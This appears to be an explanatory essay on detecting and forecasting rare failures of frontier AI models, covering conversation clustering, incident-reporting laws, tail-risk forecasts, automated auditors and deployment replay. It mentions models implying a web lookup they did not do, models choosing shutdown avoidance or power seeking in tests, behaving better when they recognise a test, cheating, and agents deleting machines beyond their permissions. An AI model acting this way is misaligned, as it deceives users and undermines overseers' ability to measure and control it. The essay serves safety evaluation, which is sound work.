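In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 real conversations cost about $50. In real use, Clio exposed a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each request looked harmless, and only the similarity between the accounts revealed the network, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss this kind of pattern.

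One reason the method can miss failure clusters is that it groups conversations by the questions asked about them in the first step. If those questions cover only what the user wanted, a thousand good replies and ten terrible ones on the same subject end up in the same cluster. An analyst also has to ask about the model's behaviour, for example whether it took an action the user had not approved. Slice discovery in medical images has an advantage here because its labels show which predictions were wrong.

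Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations, but this also hides the rarest scenes. If one in 100,000 conversations contains a certain dangerous failure, a sample of a million will include about ten. With a minimum group size of 50 users, these ten can appear only inside a larger group, whose description will probably not mention them. A company with enough conversations can solve this by taking a larger sample, provided the failures form their own group.

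Finally, the model that writes the summaries may miss the same things as the model under study. If a chatbot fails to detect signs of despair scattered over 300 messages, a related model may leave them out of the summary.

Anthropic has since applied this approach to harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automatic classifiers and clustering on about 1.5 million Claude conversations to look for ones that could undermine a user's grasp of reality or independent judgement. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate such conversations more favourably than average at the time. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find this cluster, whereas a driver knows at once when a car fails to brake for a stopped lorry.

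Google researchers built Urania, which protects privacy by adding random noise at several stages. This guarantees mathematically that no single conversation has much effect on the results, but it also reduces detail about small groups, so rare clusters are harder to find. OpenAI now automatically monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools. Before a release, the company also searches simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and it found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, had developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had looked something up. The main reason to search without a fixed list is to find behaviour like this, which no one would have thought to test for.

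### What developers must report

Carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes whether or not the automation was at fault. Model developers' reporting duties are newer, and most of the events that trigger them are much more severe.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines for these reports.

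California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
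| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and only the fourth could cover a near miss. Two require a death or injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model and the other after the developer loses control of it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that involves specified conduct, such as help with making weapons, and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk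 and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

These rules treat the two clusters differently. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could count as a serious incident in the EU, where an indirect contribution is enough. Under the code, the developer must report the death if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model helped cause it. A developer that is disputing this in court has a strong incentive to conclude that its model did not. NHTSA avoids this problem for cars by requiring companies to report a crash when they learn of it and deciding about the cause later. An ordinary suicide case of this kind would probably not count under SB 53.

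The loss of one developer's database would not count in California either. In the EU, the answer would depend on whether the damage amounts to serious harm to property, which seems unlikely for a side project's database but possible for a hospital's.

Neither set of rules requires a report for a pattern of small incidents. If an agent destroyed $10,000 worth of work for each of 500 customers, the total would be $5 million, but each loss might fall below the EU threshold, and the total would be far below California's. A thousand conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion would also go unreported if nobody came to serious harm. Similarly, Waymo did not have to include the times its cars illegally passed school buses in its crash reports.

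Under the EU code, a developer's report on a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. Regulators can therefore learn about a cluster, but only after one of its failures has caused serious harm.

Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to collecting counts by requiring operators of "companion chatbots" to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. It is debatable whether the law's definition covers a general assistant like ChatGPT. The figure will also be hard to interpret, because it counts the times the safeguard worked. An operator would report zero referrals if its chatbot missed every sign of distress or if its users were never in distress. To tell these cases apart, the state would also need an estimate of how many users showed signs of distress, like the one OpenAI published in 2025.

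## Estimating rare catastrophic failures of frontier models

Some failures are so severe that even one is unacceptable, so developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, need to estimate the risk before release instead of waiting for incident reports. Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs once in ten million queries. A test of 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing it, but a deployed model that receives a billion queries a day would produce it about 100 times daily. By the rule of three, a test would need about 30 million queries to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. The deployed model would receive that many in about 43 minutes.

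The same overall rate could come from a cluster of failures if one query in 100,000 belongs to a certain scene class and the model fails on 1% of those queries. A tester who knows the class then needs only about 300 queries from it, but a tester who doesn't know it still needs the 30 million.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that it makes the model produce a specified behaviour. A test that only counts failures might find none in 1,000 queries, but the elicitation probabilities still show how likely each query was to cause one.

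The researchers forecast three quantities for a deployment of *n* queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the *n* answers shows the behaviour, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

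All three depend heavily on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from short records, describes such extremes. It shows that the highest values in large samples from many different distributions tend towards one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

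ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score has no upper limit, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The forecast for *n* queries is the score ψ that one query in *n* exceeds. The researchers fit the line ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, where the share is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. They then extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

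Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst query has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent then falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as *n* grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000. A straight line in ψ means that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*.

| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
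|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The argument for the Gumbel form relies partly on an analogy with how a model's loss falls during training, so the evidence for it has to come mainly from experiments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the misuse tests, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. In the second group of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers used about 100,000 variations of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

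They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, where an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
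| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so the rest must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time with the tail method and 72% of the time with the bell curve. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

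Most of the misuse figures concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17. The forecast correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query exceeded 50% but a later one did.

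The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. This led to the better option in 63% of cases, and in 79% when the difference between the options was more than a hundredfold.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would span six. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the experiments don't show what happens when real users' queries differ from the test queries.

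### Measuring elicitation probabilities cheaply

Sampling hundreds of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to need fewer samples. They shift the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for this shift. The method matches ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

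The team also found that testing one answer per query can miss most of the requests that could produce a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% got at least one. Wording also affected the risk. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% when another model rephrased it without trying to get round the safeguards.

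Angell and colleagues then used extreme value theory to predict the worst query in an unseen set, with good results. However, they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests between the test and the unseen set, so nearly every request probably had rewordings in both. The experiment therefore hardly tested the forecast on a scene class missing from the test.

Their method needs access to the model's weights, but the one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps the worst tenth (for example), generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. If it takes four steps to reach the target behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 queries, it estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce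 excessively long answers. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure for choosing word fragments, and the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Where the forecast breaks for a cluster

A fitted tail describes only the kinds of query it was fitted to. In the example above, the line predicts that one query in 2.4 billion will have an elicitation probability above 50%. If one query in 100,000 also belongs to a scene class where every query has a 60% chance of failure, there is a 99% chance that the 1,000 test queries include none from that class and the fitted line stays the same. The forecast is then too low by a factor of about 24,000. At a billion queries a day, the model fails 6,000 times a day in that class.

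In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) mathematically separate the forecast's error into random noise, the effect of a curved tail, and an "occupancy term" for a rare, high-risk kind of input that appears only after release. The noise usually makes the forecast too high, a curved tail can make it too high or too low, and the occupancy term always makes it too low.

They also checked the forecast on real user prompts that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The method had worked reasonably well on artificial prompts, but on these its forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

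Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on. But the training data included the rare attacks, so the method needs examples of the dangerous class, as worst-group training does in medical imaging.

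If a developer can name the class, a simpler solution is to test it separately and multiply its failure rate by its share of queries. If nobody has named the class, the developer has to find it another way.

### Estimating low probabilities from model internals

One possibility is to calculate a failure rate from the network itself. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a small language model's most likely next word is a particular target word when inputs are drawn from a precisely defined distribution. The probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

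One study compared two ways of estimating how often a model produces a rare target word. The first, importance sampling, relies on a search for inputs that produce the word. The second records the network's activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that favours the word and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs provide a million artificial cases. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling.

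Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out weaknesses in both methods. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest words and returns an estimate of exactly zero, which could reassure a developer just as a clean test does. Recombining the parts assumes they are independent, but they often aren't, so the estimate tends to be too high. Their own method reaches the rare activations in steps, much like that of Eshra and colleagues, and was less biased. When they penalised underestimates heavily, though, the older recombination method could score better because it tended to overestimate, which may be the more useful kind of error for catastrophic risks.

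These experiments used networks of one to four layers and treated a single word as the failure. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network, and the estimate is more accurate than sampling. So far the method works for wide, untrained networks with random weights. A method that worked for trained frontier models could estimate the probability of a failure nobody had yet seen, but someone would still have to define the inputs and the failure formally, which is much harder for "a user in distress" than for a single word.

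### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a language model that tests another by acting out scenarios. Anthropic released a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. Each test starts from a seed, a short written instruction that describes a situation. The auditor then plays the users and simulates the software tools over many turns, and a third model judges the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

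Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seeds and ran each on every model with two auditors, for 362 conversations per model. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on how many seeds could provoke a behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". If ten of the 181 seeds led to deception, that would not imply that the model deceives 5.5% of its users. Comparisons between models that face the same seeds are more informative.

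Petri tests for many behaviours, while Bloom, also from Anthropic, generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour. Researchers can therefore use Bloom to investigate a behaviour they suspect from Petri's results, although the rates it measures apply only to its generated scenarios. Anthropic says Petri 3.0 connects the two tools. It has handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that the results will be independent of any AI company. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

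Auditors are good at finding scenes that a fixed test leaves out, but their seeds still come from people's ideas about what could go wrong. A search may also miss a failure by looking in the wrong place or, as Jones and colleagues point out, find one that no real user would ever trigger.

### Replaying past conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the last reply, and have an unreleased model write it instead. Other models then check the new replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and any new kinds. After release, they repeat the measurement on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

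The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, because many rates had barely changed.

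The largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

For coding agents, a replay also has to simulate files, websites and other tools, since an unreleased model shouldn't run commands on live systems. Another model simulated the tools' responses. When it had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code and records of past tool use, a GPT-5.4 judge could barely distinguish its output from real sessions.

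Replay is especially useful for finding clusters because it contains scene classes nobody has named, in roughly their natural proportions. But it is only a sample, and Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%. Replay also keeps the old model's earlier replies, so it can't show a new model gradually leading a distressed user astray. In early experiments by Williams and colleagues, generating several new turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates concerned common behaviours.

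### What each method can establish

Searching shows that a failure exists, while sampling estimates how often it occurs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between rare event "exploration" and "estimation". A developer needs both, because an auditor who finds a failure doesn't know how often it occurs, and a developer who finds no failures in a sample doesn't know which scenes the sample lacked.

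| Method | What it can establish | Main gap for a rare scene class |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the tail | How much worse the worst query gets as use grows | The test may contain no member of the class |
| Estimate from model internals | Rates too low for sampling to measure | It works only for simple failures in small networks |
| Automated auditor | That a failure exists and what triggers it | It gives no rate for real use |
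| Replay of past traffic | How often a behaviour is likely to occur in similar use | The sample is too small for the rarest classes |

Auditing and traffic searches work better together. Suppose an auditor finds that a model gives dangerous advice in one scene class, and a search of past traffic shows that the class makes up one query in 100,000. If the model then fails on 40 of 2,000 generated queries from the class, the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.00001, or one failure in five million queries. At a billion queries a day, that means about 200 failures daily. Both measurements are feasible, but the estimate will be too high if the generated queries are harder than real ones.

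### How far the driving cases carry over

Much of the reasoning about cars applies directly to frontier models. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, and a good average score can hide a class of cases that the model handles badly. Fixes need to be checked in deployment and again in every new version, as the later drop in OpenAI's self-harm scores showed.

Frontier models face a much wider range of possible inputs than robotaxis, though. A road has a limited number of users and rules, and people had already described most of the scenes in the driving cases. A language model may have to handle any subject, in any language, with any combination of tools. A list of scene classes will therefore leave out more for a frontier model than for a robotaxi, so replay and auditing matter more.

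The natural frequency of a scene matters little for deliberate misuse, because an attacker looks for a wording that works and can repeat it. If a query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of success. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to work. Developers therefore need to estimate how much effort a successful attack would take. Limiting repeated attempts could help, but it would not prevent accidental failures spread across millions of users.

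Developers also replace models often. The study by Williams and colleagues covers four releases in about eight months. Carmakers update their software too, so the difference is one of degree, and field data from one model is still of some use for the next. In the study, the previous model's rate of a behaviour was a hard forecast to beat, and many behaviours varied more within one model's time in use than between one model and the next. That is encouraging for common behaviours, but for catastrophic ones it would be risky to assume that a new model with new abilities resembles the old one.

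A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. Replay largely removes this problem for chat.

Audits still often look like tests. Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, which reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. But some models then missed the hidden opportunities to misbehave, which can make them look safer than they are. In a later project, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, and the audits passed as real use in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so greater realism did not expose much hidden misbehaviour, at least in those tests.

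The most important difference is the size of the harm. NHTSA recognised the Tesla pattern after eleven crashes and one death. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, regulators and developers cannot wait for repeated failures to reveal a pattern. Field data without a catastrophe cannot prove that the risk is low enough either. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophe happens less than once in 1,000 years, a developer would need about 3,000 years of unchanged use without one.

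Developers can make the risk of a catastrophe easier to estimate by dividing it into steps. Most catastrophes would require several, such as a model giving a harmful answer, a filter missing it, and a person being able to act on it. Each step may be common enough to measure even when the whole sequence is not. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is conditional on the earlier steps, because an attacker skilled enough to get a harmful answer may also be better at evading the filter and acting on the answer.

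### Milder failures as a warning

In driving, engineers can identify a cluster of failures from near misses long before they could from crashes, and the same may be possible for frontier models. An agent that deletes the wrong virtual machines without asking and one that shuts down part of a power grid might both be exceeding their permissions for the same reason. If agents overstepped 600 times a day and one overstep in 10,000 were as serious as the grid shutdown, a case that serious would occur about every 17 days. A company could notice the problem from the milder oversteps on the first day and start fixing it.

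This reasoning assumes that mild and catastrophic failures have the same cause, which may not be true. After Waymo fixed one prediction fault, its vehicles still passed some school buses illegally, although the passes had looked alike from outside. A catastrophic failure could also require an ability or opportunity that is absent from every mild case. Schwarzer and Niekum state the general objection that if scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecast based on the common inputs can succeed.

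Developers can test whether a mild failure and a severe one share a cause by fixing the mild one and checking in a simulation whether the severe one also becomes less frequent. They could also check whether the two rise and fall together across model versions. OpenAI's trials of continuously running agents produced no severe breach, so they can't show how the two are related. A simulation designed to provoke severe breaches would be more informative, provided the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

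A good warning sign can stop working once developers train against it, because the model may learn to avoid mild failures while keeping the weakness that causes severe ones. A falling count of mild failures would then be misleading. Schwarzer and Niekum faced this risk because their training score covered only the first word of each reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.
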